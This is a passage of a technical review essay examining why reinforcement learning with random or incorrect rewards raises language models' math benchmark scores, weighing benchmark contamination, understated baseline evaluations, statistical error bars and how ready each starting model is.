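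It is less clear that these layers hold memories of test questions. The results on MinervaMath were much like those on MATH-500, yet Wu and colleagues had found almost no sign that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remembered MinervaMath. When given the first 60 percent of each of the benchmark's 272 questions, the model completed only one. If the same layers matter equally on a benchmark the model does not seem to remember, they may do something other than recall.

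The definition of "leaked" adds to this doubt because it covers every question the model learned to answer, for whatever reason. It would include questions the model now gets right because it finishes its solution instead of rambling, or because it switched from ordinary language to code. Under random rewards, most of the MATH-500 gain came from such switches. The internal differences between leaked and stable questions may partly reflect these changes in style. Oddly, the untrained model also scored 78 percent on questions selected because it had got them wrong. Differences in prompts or sampling might explain this, but that would mean the model could already solve many of these questions some of the time.

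Yan and colleagues also tried to control the effect by strengthening or weakening ten neurons in a layer while the model was answering. In layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy by 4.4 points on the benchmarks the researchers considered contaminated, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. The intervention had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. However, the method for choosing neurons favoured those that promote the tokens of the correct answer. Strengthening such neurons could raise accuracy even if the model had memorised nothing, although one would then expect some benefit on LiveMathBench too.

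A later version of the test avoids this problem. A simple classifier uses the model's state at layer 19 to flag questions that look leaked. For each flagged question, the program halves the activity of 50 neurons chosen with the help of the classifier. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and halving the neurons' activity made the model fail 19 of the 128. The classifier flagged no questions on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, and only three of 200 on two other recent benchmarks.

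This is the best internal evidence for recall, because the intervention affected MATH-500 but barely affected newer tests. However, it undid only 15 percent of the newly correct answers, and the classifier may respond to the familiar style of MATH-500 questions rather than to a memory of each one.

The results for other models are mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5 to 2.6 percent. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern under the logit lens, but copying activations did not reveal the same role for its middle layers. Yan and colleagues also found a small gain from spurious rewards on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that this gain came from better formatting or from skills the model already had, rather than from recall.

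### Changing the numbers in known problems

A model that had only memorised final answers should fail when someone changes the numbers in a question. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in problems from common benchmarks. This is evidence that the model was not just recalling final answers, though it could have memorised a worked solution or a program and filled in the new numbers.

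*VAR-MATH* (2025) turned competition questions into templates and tested models on multiple versions of each. Several 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 36.9 and 78.6 percent on the original AMC 2023 questions, but between 2.5 and 56.4 percent on the new versions. The paper concludes that much of their apparent success may come from overfitting to the original benchmark.

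But the new test is also stricter, because a model has to solve every version of a question to get credit. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving each of three versions would solve all three only 51 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent, even with no memory of the original. Some of the drop therefore comes from inconsistency. Large drops still suggest that many models did better with the published numbers than they would with others.

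### Recall and habit can overlap

Mao and colleagues distinguish remembering an answer from learning how to answer. They consider a model to be generalising when it applies a familiar procedure to a new problem, even if it has seen many similar problems. The distinction is useful here because a model might remember only the final number, the whole derivation, or just that such problems usually come with a Python program.

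The code explanation and the recall explanation are compatible. If Qwen2.5-Math learned from pages that paired benchmark questions with Python solutions, a familiar question could lead it to recall both the coding style and parts of the solution. Training that made the model write code more often would then also make it recall more. This would fit Shao and colleagues' finding that the model stopped using code when they rewrote a problem as a story.

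An amplified coding habit should help the model solve new competition-style problems on which code is useful, while memorised answers should not. Results on RandomCalculation do not show which explanation is right, because code helps little with its problems.

Chen and colleagues defend their experiments against the charge of contamination by noting that none of their training datasets appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. But the main concern is that the model may have seen the test questions, which using new training data does not rule out. Their gain with a distilled Llama model is a better argument, because the base model showed little sign of remembering MATH-500, although later training on DeepSeek's reasoning could have exposed the distilled model to similar questions.

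### Random rewards as a test for contamination

If random rewards bring out memorised answers, developers could use them to check whether a model has seen a benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI did this for its Olmo 3 models. The developers removed overlaps between the data for reinforcement learning, the pretraining data and the test questions. They then trained the base model with coin-toss rewards, following Shao and colleagues' method. They expected scores to rise if the model had seen many of the test questions.

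On every benchmark, the scores either stayed flat, with some random variation, or fell. With correct rewards, the same base model improved sharply on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 within the first few hundred steps. The developers take the flat or falling scores as evidence that they had removed the test questions from the model's earlier training data.

The result fits that conclusion but only weakly supports it. Qwen2.5-7B could complete a fifth of the MATH-500 questions from partial text, yet random rewards did not raise its score, so a model can be contaminated even when its score stays flat. A rising score would not prove contamination either, since Mao and colleagues saw random rewards produce large gains on newly generated problems in some versions of Olmo 3. Searching the institute's published training data for the test questions is a more direct check, but nobody outside Alibaba can do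 that for Qwen2.5-Math.

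## The view that the starting scores were understated

A gain looks larger than it is if the starting score is measured too low, a possibility the explanations so far have not considered. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning had understated the starting scores. The seven included *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on training with one example, and three papers that rewarded models for confidence.

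They compared each paper's starting scores with scores for the same models from Alibaba's own releases or from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025). They did not run the models again. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score in the paper was lower than the untrained model's score in these other evaluations.

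### Recalculating the gains

Shao and colleagues reported that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent for the same model, and the papers on two other training methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, reported 64.8 and 63.6 percent. The gap of about 15 points equals 70 percent of the gain from random rewards.

Neither side published a full recalculation, so the table subtracts three different starting scores from the final scores of Shao and colleagues. The highest starting score, 72.2, is the best that Wu and colleagues got from the untrained model.

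| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4 | Gain from 64.3 | Gain from 72.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

If the starting score is 64.3 percent, random rewards produce less than half the gain of correct ones, rather than almost three quarters. The correct reward still beats the random one by 7.7 points, because the starting score doesn't affect the differences between rewards. The figures in the last two columns are rough, because they combine a starting score from one test set-up with a final score from another.

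### One model, many scores

The 49.4 percent figure was not a mistake, since other groups got nearly the same score with the same question format. Wu and colleagues tested models on MATH-500 with and without the chat template, which Alibaba's base models never saw in pretraining. They also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, with the average of 16 sampled answers. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

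| Untrained model | No template, greedy | No template, sampled | Template, greedy | Template, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 |

The template lowers the scores of the two Qwen base models by between 20 and 28 points. It makes almost no difference to the Qwen instruct model, which Alibaba trained on text in that format.

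Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern a few months earlier in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0 percent when it saw only the question, 61.6 with four worked examples, and 50.6 with Alibaba's template. It scored 0.0 with the template that DeepSeek had used to train its R1-Zero model. A team that measured its starting score with DeepSeek's template could therefore report a gain of almost 70 points even if training had only brought the model back to its score with no template.

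To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 questions from the MATH training set and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time, whereas the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably with one. Alibaba has said that it used question-answer pairs to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that it joined each question directly to its answer, which would make a bare question the most familiar format, but they could not check this against the training data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that the template also significantly changes the scores of a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

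The starting score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts. These were Alibaba's default, the prompts from SimpleRL-Zoo and from Hochlehnert and colleagues, a short one that put "Math Problem:" before the question, and the meaningless placeholder text. The last column below gives the accuracy on readable answers, which is the score divided by the share of answers the checker could read.

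| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable answers | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 63 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 82 |

Changing the prompt must also affect how well the model solves the problems. If the default prompt only made the model present its answers badly, the last column would be roughly constant, but it ranges from 63 to 82 percent. The "Math Problem:" prompt also raised the score even though it made fewer answers readable.

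With no training, the placeholder text produced a gain within two points of the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues note that other randomly chosen prompts did not always help, so this result is not typical. Still, the 21-point gain from random rewards is hard to describe as an improvement in reasoning when filler text raised the score nearly as much.

### Would a better test also raise the trained models' scores?

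A reader of the post by Chandak and colleagues objected that a better test set-up might add 15 points to the scores both before and after training, leaving the gain unchanged. To rule this out, someone would have to test both the original and the trained model under the same set-up. The reader also found the starting score of 49 percent believable, since Alibaba's own report gave the base model only 55.4 percent with four worked examples.

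Chandak and his co-authors replied that Alibaba's figure was for the full MATH dataset and so could not be compared with scores on MATH-500. They agreed that retesting all the models would be best, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Their main point was that if a change in test settings can raise accuracy, it is doubtful that the training improved the model's reasoning. This is a weaker claim than saying the gains were false. The reader came away thinking that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, which seems fair.

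The post by Chandak and colleagues also makes a mismatched comparison, between a trained model that saw only the question and an untrained one that also saw worked examples. They acknowledge that this is not entirely fair, but argue that worked examples require no training, so training that improves reasoning should at least raise scores more than they do.

The results of Wu and colleagues do not fully meet the objection either. They repeated the training with the set-up of Shao and colleagues and found that on MATH-500 the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the template, only reached the score the untrained model gets without it. They conclude that most of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template. But the comparison lacks the trained model's score without the template. If that were also about 72 percent, training would have done little more than repair the damage done by the template,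 but a score of 85 percent would show that training had added something a change of format could not.

There is good evidence that, for correct rewards, the better set-up does not raise every score equally. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on math problems. In the same evaluation that gave the untrained model 64.3 percent, SimpleRL-Zoo scored 76.9 percent, LIMR 76.5 and Oat-Zero 79.4. Their gains of 12 to 15 points are in line with the recalculated gain of 14.2 for the ground-truth reward. If this evaluation raised every score by 15 points, models like the one Shao and colleagues trained to 78.5 percent should have scored above 90. Even Alibaba's own instruct model scored only 82.9.

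It is also to be expected, given that the template had little effect on the instruct model. Once a model has learned to work in a format, switching to a better one raises its score less.

No outside group appears to have done the same test for the models trained on random rewards. In the closest experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ground-truth, format and random rewards under each of the five prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing. They report that models trained with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts reached similar final scores. Before training, the model scored 49.4, 55.8 and 63.2 percent with these prompts, so similar final scores imply that the gain is up to about 14 points smaller with the better prompts.

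Shao and colleagues published these results as curves, without a table of final scores. In their main experiment, the random-reward run had reached 65.0 percent by step 150, roughly where these curves stop. If the SimpleRL-Zoo run was also near that level, random rewards had added only about two points by then, although the main run gained almost six more points by step 300. The team describes its results as robust to the choice of prompt, which seems true of the final scores but much less true of the gains.

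Shao and colleagues suggest that prompts bring out some of the behaviours that training easily brings out, and that training can also bring out others. This would explain why models given better prompts start with higher scores but do not end with higher ones. It also means that Shao and colleagues disagree with their critics less than it first seems, because both think the model could have achieved much of the gain without training.

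Other researchers may now be able to retest the trained models, since the Spurious Rewards team included a link to models in its June 2025 post about the placeholder text. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed how such a retest might work, though with other models, in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They averaged 32 single attempts per problem and used matched settings. Open-RS3, a small model with a published score of 46.7 percent on AIME 2024, scored 30.9 percent. Other models scored higher than their developers had reported. A Nemotron model, for example, had a published score of 79.3 percent on AMC but scored 85.7 percent in the retest. Published scores can therefore be too high or too low after training, as they can before it.

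### What a low baseline leaves unexplained

Results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B show that understated starting scores cannot be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 41.6 percent for this model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6 and Wu and colleagues up to 67.6. Its starting score was even more understated than that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet random rewards raised it by less. The text by Shao and colleagues describes only the other rewards as clearly helping this model, but their summary chart shows that random rewards also raised its score by 16 to 17 points. The resulting score of about 58 percent was still below the 64.6 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured without any training. The ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards raised the score by about 31 points on average, to about five points above the highest score measured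 for the untrained model. A low starting score leaves room for an easy gain, but something else must determine how much of that gain each reward produces.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, one of the criticised papers, had examined part of this problem. Accuracy rose closely in step with the number of answer boxes, and the researchers concluded that better formatting contributed a lot to the gain. On MATH-500 and two other tests, accuracy kept rising after the number of boxes had levelled off, which they thought might be a separate improvement in reasoning. This later gain might also be the kind that a better prompt produces, since the five prompts above changed accuracy on readable answers by up to 19 points without any training.

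### What a sound comparison needs

The right baseline depends on the claim. For the claim that random rewards change how a model responds to Alibaba's default prompt, it is 49.4 percent. For a claim about reasoning ability, it should be the best score the untrained model can reach with ordinary prompts and settings, and the trained model should be scored the same way. Researchers should choose the prompts using separate questions, since picking the best of many prompts on the test itself would inflate the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests, allowing enough length for the model to finish, and using a checker that recognises equivalent forms of an answer.

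Both scores also need error bars. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is about

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

A score of 70 percent on the 500 questions of MATH-500 has a standard error of 2.0 points. For a score of 20 percent on a 30-question AIME test, the standard error is 7.3 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 14 points in either direction.

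Comparisons are more precise when both versions of a model answer the same questions. If their results differ on a share d of the questions and the gain is g, the standard error of the gain is

√((d − g²) / n)

If random rewards raise the MATH-500 score by 6.5 points and the two versions of the model differ on a fifth of the questions, the standard error is 2.0 points. Even the smaller, recalculated gain would then be clearly distinguishable from chance, provided both scores came from the same set-up. On AIME, a model that gains five questions and loses two improves by ten points, with a standard error of 8.6 points.

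Scores also vary when the same model is run on the same test again. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and saw scores differ by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. They recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. Changing the computing cluster moved one model's AIME score by as much as eight points. The seeds in that study affected only the testing, so training also needs to be repeated with several seeds. This is especially important with random rewards, because some training runs improved the same OLMo model a great deal and others hardly at all.

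Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard of at least three seeds, the same number of attempts for the trained and untrained models, and at least one test that shows no sign of leaked questions. They also propose reporting how often a model declines to answer, because a model that attempts more questions can score higher without knowing more.

None of this shows whether a gain came from the information in the reward. To test that, researchers need control runs with random rewards, preferably in several model families. Each control has to start from the same model as the main run, because a flat result for one model doesn't rule out a gain from random rewards in another. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, and one version gained more on average than the other.

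Researchers in 2026 have adopted parts of this practice. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested whether training a model on synthetic reasoning problems improved its scores on other tasks. Its controls used the same data, model and training recipe and changed only the reward. The average score on the other tasks fell by 0.03 points with a format reward and by 1.33 with a random one, but rose with the correct reward. This is much better evidence that the correct reward mattered than a comparison with the untrained model alone, because it rules out the possibility that any training of this kind would have helped.

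Yan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on six benchmarks before and after training with rewards based on incorrect labels. Qwen3-8B started high and still gained substantially, while the other two stayed low. The effect therefore depends on the model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of Qwen3-8B's gain a better prompt would have produced without training.

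## The view that gains depend on how ready the starting model is

In almost every experiment so far, random rewards helped some models and not others, even when the training settings were identical. Several researchers think the difference depends on how close the starting model already is to doing the task well. On this view, even a poor reward can produce the small change that a nearly ready model needs, while other models need a reward that depends on which answers are right. Coding habits, remembered questions or ordinary skill could each make a model ready. If this view is right, spurious rewards should also work outside the Qwen family and outside mathematics, wherever the model suits the task.

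### Matching models with tasks

In August 2025, Wu and colleagues tested this prediction in *Mirage or Method?*. (They are a different team from the one that built RandomCalculation.) They measured how well a model suits a task by its pass@k before training. For each question they sampled n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If two of 16 answers are correct, 23 percent of the possible groups of eight contain neither, so the question counts as 0.77 towards the average for pass@8.

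The team compared the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three math tests and several collections of logic puzzles. SynLogic generates 35 types of puzzle. BBH and its harder successor BBEH test multi-step reasoning. KOR-Bench has five categories of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Qwen had high pass@k on mathematics, and both models had high pass@k on KOR-Bench's Operation and Counterfactual categories. The team classed all other pairings of model and task as weak.

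Neither model could complete a single truncated KOR-Bench question word for word. Operation and Counterfactual therefore provided a strong pairing of model and task without the signs of leaked questions found in the Qwen math results.

The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer got the same reward. For the logic tests, the models trained on easy SynLogic puzzles, so the KOR-Bench scores measure transfer to other kinds of puzzle. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

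| Model and test | Pairing | Start | Correct reward | Random | Incorrect label | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, BBH | weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
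| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the Operation puzzles, which neither model seems to have seen before. Every spurious reward raised both models' scores on them. Llama wrote no code on these puzzles before or after training with spurious rewards, so a coding habit cannot explain its gain. Qwen's result on MATH-500 is also hard to explain by its use of code. Under random rewards, its use of code rose from 89 to 94 percent and its score rose by 16.7 points, although Shao and colleagues had found that this model does better without code.

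The rule has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points in a weak pairing, and incorrect labels lowered its Counterfactual score in a strong one. *Mirage or Method?* gives no numerical threshold for a strong pairing. Qwen solved more BBH questions in one attempt than MATH-500 questions, yet its pairing with BBH counts as weak. Without a threshold fixed in advance, it is hard to tell how much the rule predicts results rather than describing them afterward.

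The starting scores are a bigger problem. Qwen's starting score of 40.8 percent on MATH-500 is well below the 64.6 percent that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured without training, and even its score after random rewards is below 64.6 percent. The starting score on Operation may also be too low. In an experiment with a single training puzzle, the team's selection rule picked one that Qwen never solved. All the rewards were zero for 300 steps, so all the advantages were zero too, which left no reward signal to learn from. Yet the results table shows the score on Operation rising from 27.2 percent before training to 69.2 percent after this run.

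Unless the table describes a different run, the nearly unchanged model could already score about 69 percent under the conditions used to test the trained models, which is more than it scored after training on random rewards. For Qwen at least, the Operation gains may mostly reflect a poor measurement of the starting model.

The team tested two other surprising methods in the same way. Training on one selected math question raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 to 65.2 percent, and training on one random question raised it to 58.7, but neither helped Llama on that test. Training only on wrong answers, by making them less likely, brought Qwen to 68.7 percent on MATH-500. On SynLogic, training only on wrong answers left Qwen at 1.5 percent, while training only on right answers raised it to 24.8. Penalising mistakes seems to be enough only when the model has a good alternative.

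### Stronger models and harder questions

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about model strength, which they define relative to the questions. They observed that weaker models improved less under random rewards, and that training curves were smoother for models that started near 70 percent than for those that started near 50.

The main example for this view outside Qwen is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 11 points before the run collapsed. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make similar gains.

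With random rewards on past AIME questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stalled, but the distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, improved steadily in the early passes through the data. Readiness looks like a good explanation for why the same reward helped the stronger models and not the weaker one.

However, QwQ-32B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so the distilled Llama model is the only one showing the result outside the Qwen family. The paper also contradicts itself about contamination. Its main text says the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but an appendix presents Llama and QwQ as uncontaminated families because nobody has reported contamination in them. If the main text is right, the Llama gain is poor evidence against the recall view.

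The length limit may also have affected the result. Chen and colleagues let the distilled model and QwQ-32B write up to 8,192 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Models that imitate R1 write long solutions with many checks and restarts, so some of their solutions probably hit even the higher limit before reaching an answer. Training that made the solutions shorter would then raise the score without improving the reasoning.

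The distilled model failed on 172 of the 500 questions before training and answered 55 more correctly afterward. If a third of the failures were unfinished answers that the trained model finished correctly, that would account for the whole gain. The published results include no count of unfinished answers, so this is a guess. It also would not explain why random rewards should shorten the solutions.

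### The damage formula

To explain why strong models benefit more, Chen and colleagues calculated how much useful signal a coin toss destroys. Suppose that n_c of the G answers in a group are correct. Let r̄ be the group's average reward. The total push towards correct answers, before division by the standard deviation, is

S = Σ (r_k − r̄)

where the sum runs over the correct answers. Under the ground-truth reward, each correct answer gets 1 and the average is n_c / G, so

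S_ideal = n_c · (1 − n_c / G) = n_c (G − n_c) / G

They define the damage as S_ideal − S. Under a coin toss, every r_k has the same expected value as r̄, so the expected value of S is zero and the expected damage is

n_c (G − n_c) / G

The damage is 3 for a group of 16 answers with 12 correct, and it falls to 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve.

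But the expected damage equals the whole ideal signal. A strong model loses less only because the true reward would have improved it less, and the expected push towards correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with 4 correct answers out of 16 has the same expected damage as one with 12. For models that are right less than half the time, getting stronger increases the expected damage.

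A further theorem in the paper separates two kinds of mistake. Let f be the number of wrong answers that get a reward and g the number of right answers that don't. For strong models, the theorem shows that less of the damage comes from cases in which f is larger than g. This is true, but largely because a strong model has few wrong answers to reward. Rearranging the definition gives

damage = (n_c · f + (G − n_c) · g) / G

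On average, the coin rewards half the wrong answers and withholds the reward from half the right ones. If n_c of the G answers are right, the two kinds of error do the same total damage on average, n_c (G − n_c) / 2G, however strong the model is. With 12 right answers out of 16, the coin rewards an average of two wrong answers and fails to reward six right ones, but each rewarded wrong answer does three times as much damage as each unrewarded right one.

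The theory better explains how smooth the curves are. When n_c of G answers are right, the variance of the damage is n_c (G − n_c) / 4G, which is largest when half are right. But the predicted effect is small. If all questions were equally hard, the typical fluctuation at 70 percent accuracy would be only about 8 percent smaller than at 50 percent. The formula helps describe how much random rewards disturb a model, but it doesn't explain why the disturbance would improve it.

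### One model at 37 stages of training

Qwen and Llama differ in architecture, training data and developer. Mao and colleagues avoided these differences by following a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, through 25 saved versions (checkpoints) from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and held back 200 for testing. A typical problem is to work out the change from buying three items at $8 each.

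Each run had 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote four answers to one question, each at most 96 tokens long. The researchers froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, a method called LoRA that needs fewer computing resources. For each checkpoint, they did four runs with correct rewards and eight with rewards decided by coin toss.

They describe three stages. A "dormant" checkpoint hardly improves with either correct or random rewards. A "receptive" one improves only with correct rewards. An "autodidactic" (self-taught) one can make large gains even with random rewards. The table gives the clearest example of each, with starting scores in percent and average gains in points.

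| Checkpoint | Stage | Start | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | dormant | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | receptive | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | autodidactic | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |

Two checkpoints of a model can have the same score but differ in readiness. The model scored 3.5 percent after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, but the best run with correct rewards ended at 8.5 percent from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0 percent from the later one. Each checkpoint had only four runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

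Mao and colleagues report a similar order of stages on other questions and in other models, with different timing. On questions that required combining invented facts about people and cities, correct rewards already raised the 462-billion-token checkpoint's score to 97.5 percent. Random rewards fit the pattern less well on these questions. Their highest scores, up to 81.0 percent, came in mid-training, but the average score fell at all four mid-training checkpoints tested. The largest single gain, from 1.5 to 52.0 percent, came late in pretraining. In Olmo 3, random rewards produced large gains only late in mid-training, when the average score rose from 30.0 to 47.7 percent. SmolLM2, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, did not get past the receptive stage at any of the four checkpoints tested.

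### Best runs and averages

The description of the third stage relies heavily on the best runs. Four of the eight runs accounted for all of the 26.8-point average gain, while the other four ended slightly below their starting score on average. The average score fell at four of the twelve mid-training checkpoints.

The published scores give an average gain of 3.7 points for the 96 random-reward runs that started from mid-training checkpoints, although 56 of these runs ended below their starting score and only 39 ended above it. The 200 runs that started from pretraining checkpoints gained an average of 1.3 points. Mao and colleagues report that final scores were 17.3 points higher for mid-training than for pretraining, but about 15 of those points were present before any reinforcement learning. Mid-training therefore widened the spread of the results much more than it raised their average.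 Fifteen of the mid-training runs ended at 50 percent or higher, while none of the pretraining runs did.

High scores were also often temporary. In mid-training, 35 runs reached 50 percent at a scheduled test, but 20 of them had fallen below that by the end. In a separate experiment, five runs got correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the remaining 450. One of them scored 90.5 percent at step 100 and 3.0 percent at the end. These drops are what one would expect from a random walk, which can leave a good region as easily as it enters one.

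Some of the improvement may be in how the model presents its answers. The main scores come from a lenient checker, which looks for a number after four hash signs and, if it finds none, looks elsewhere. A strict checker accepts only an answer on its own line in the requested format. Under strict scoring, all 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50 percent, and 11 scored zero. Many of their answers were still mathematically right, so the lenient gains are not simply false.

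But the lenient checker can also misgrade a model that answers a question and then invents another, because the checker may pick a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 41.5 percent before any training with rewards, instead of 2.5 percent. The "receptive" model could already solve many of the problems, and correct rewards probably helped partly by teaching it to stop after answering.

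### The same answers and rewards for two checkpoints

In normal training, a better model also writes better answers, so it trains on different material than a weaker model does. To separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the answers, Mao and colleagues had two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, each write a set of answers to the training questions. They assigned coin-toss rewards to these answers and trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within each set, the two checkpoints trained on the same answers and rewards, and their add-on matrices started from the same values. The researchers repeated all four combinations 16 times.

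The table gives the results in percent. The last column uses the alternative scoring that stops at a new question.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Start | Average gain | Best final score | Average with alternative scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 41.5 → 28.8 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 | 14.5 → 38.4 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 | 41.5 → 21.2 |
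| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 | 14.5 → 39.3 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from both sets of answers. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers that happened to get a reward, so the kind of damage Chen and colleagues describe cannot explain the difference. Clipping cannot explain it either, because this experiment did not use it. The difference must therefore depend on something about the model being trained.

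The statistical support is weaker than the averages suggest. Mao and colleagues planned six tests in advance, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That test showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more when trained on the other checkpoint's answers, but not that it improved more often.

The contrast between the two checkpoints is sharper under the alternative scoring. The mid-training checkpoint now gains about 24 points with either set, and none of its 32 runs loses more than ten points. The pretraining checkpoint, which looked unresponsive under the original scoring, now changes a lot, mostly for the worse. The same noise seems to have improved the mid-training checkpoint and damaged the pretraining checkpoint, even though the latter started far ahead under this scoring.

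Some of the improvement may still come from how the model presents its answers. As the mid-training checkpoint's scores rose, the share of its answers with a marker or answer box fell from 93.5 percent to about half. The lenient checker reads the number after a marker first, so a model that calculates correctly but writes the wrong number after the marker would score higher by leaving the marker out.

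### Questions made of random tokens

If random rewards bring out a skill, something in the input must prompt the model to use it. Mao and colleagues tested this with the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5 percent. They replaced the training questions with other text but still tested the model on real word problems. In four of the five conditions, the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In the fifth, the whole prompt was random tokens.

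| Training input | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5 percent or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word problems | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Word problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the math instruction | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

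A model can evidently reach 68.5 percent on arithmetic after training with random rewards on questions that contain no arithmetic. This is hard to explain if the model learns by solving the training problems. Training on real word problems did no better on average than training on random tokens, and almost half of those runs collapsed.

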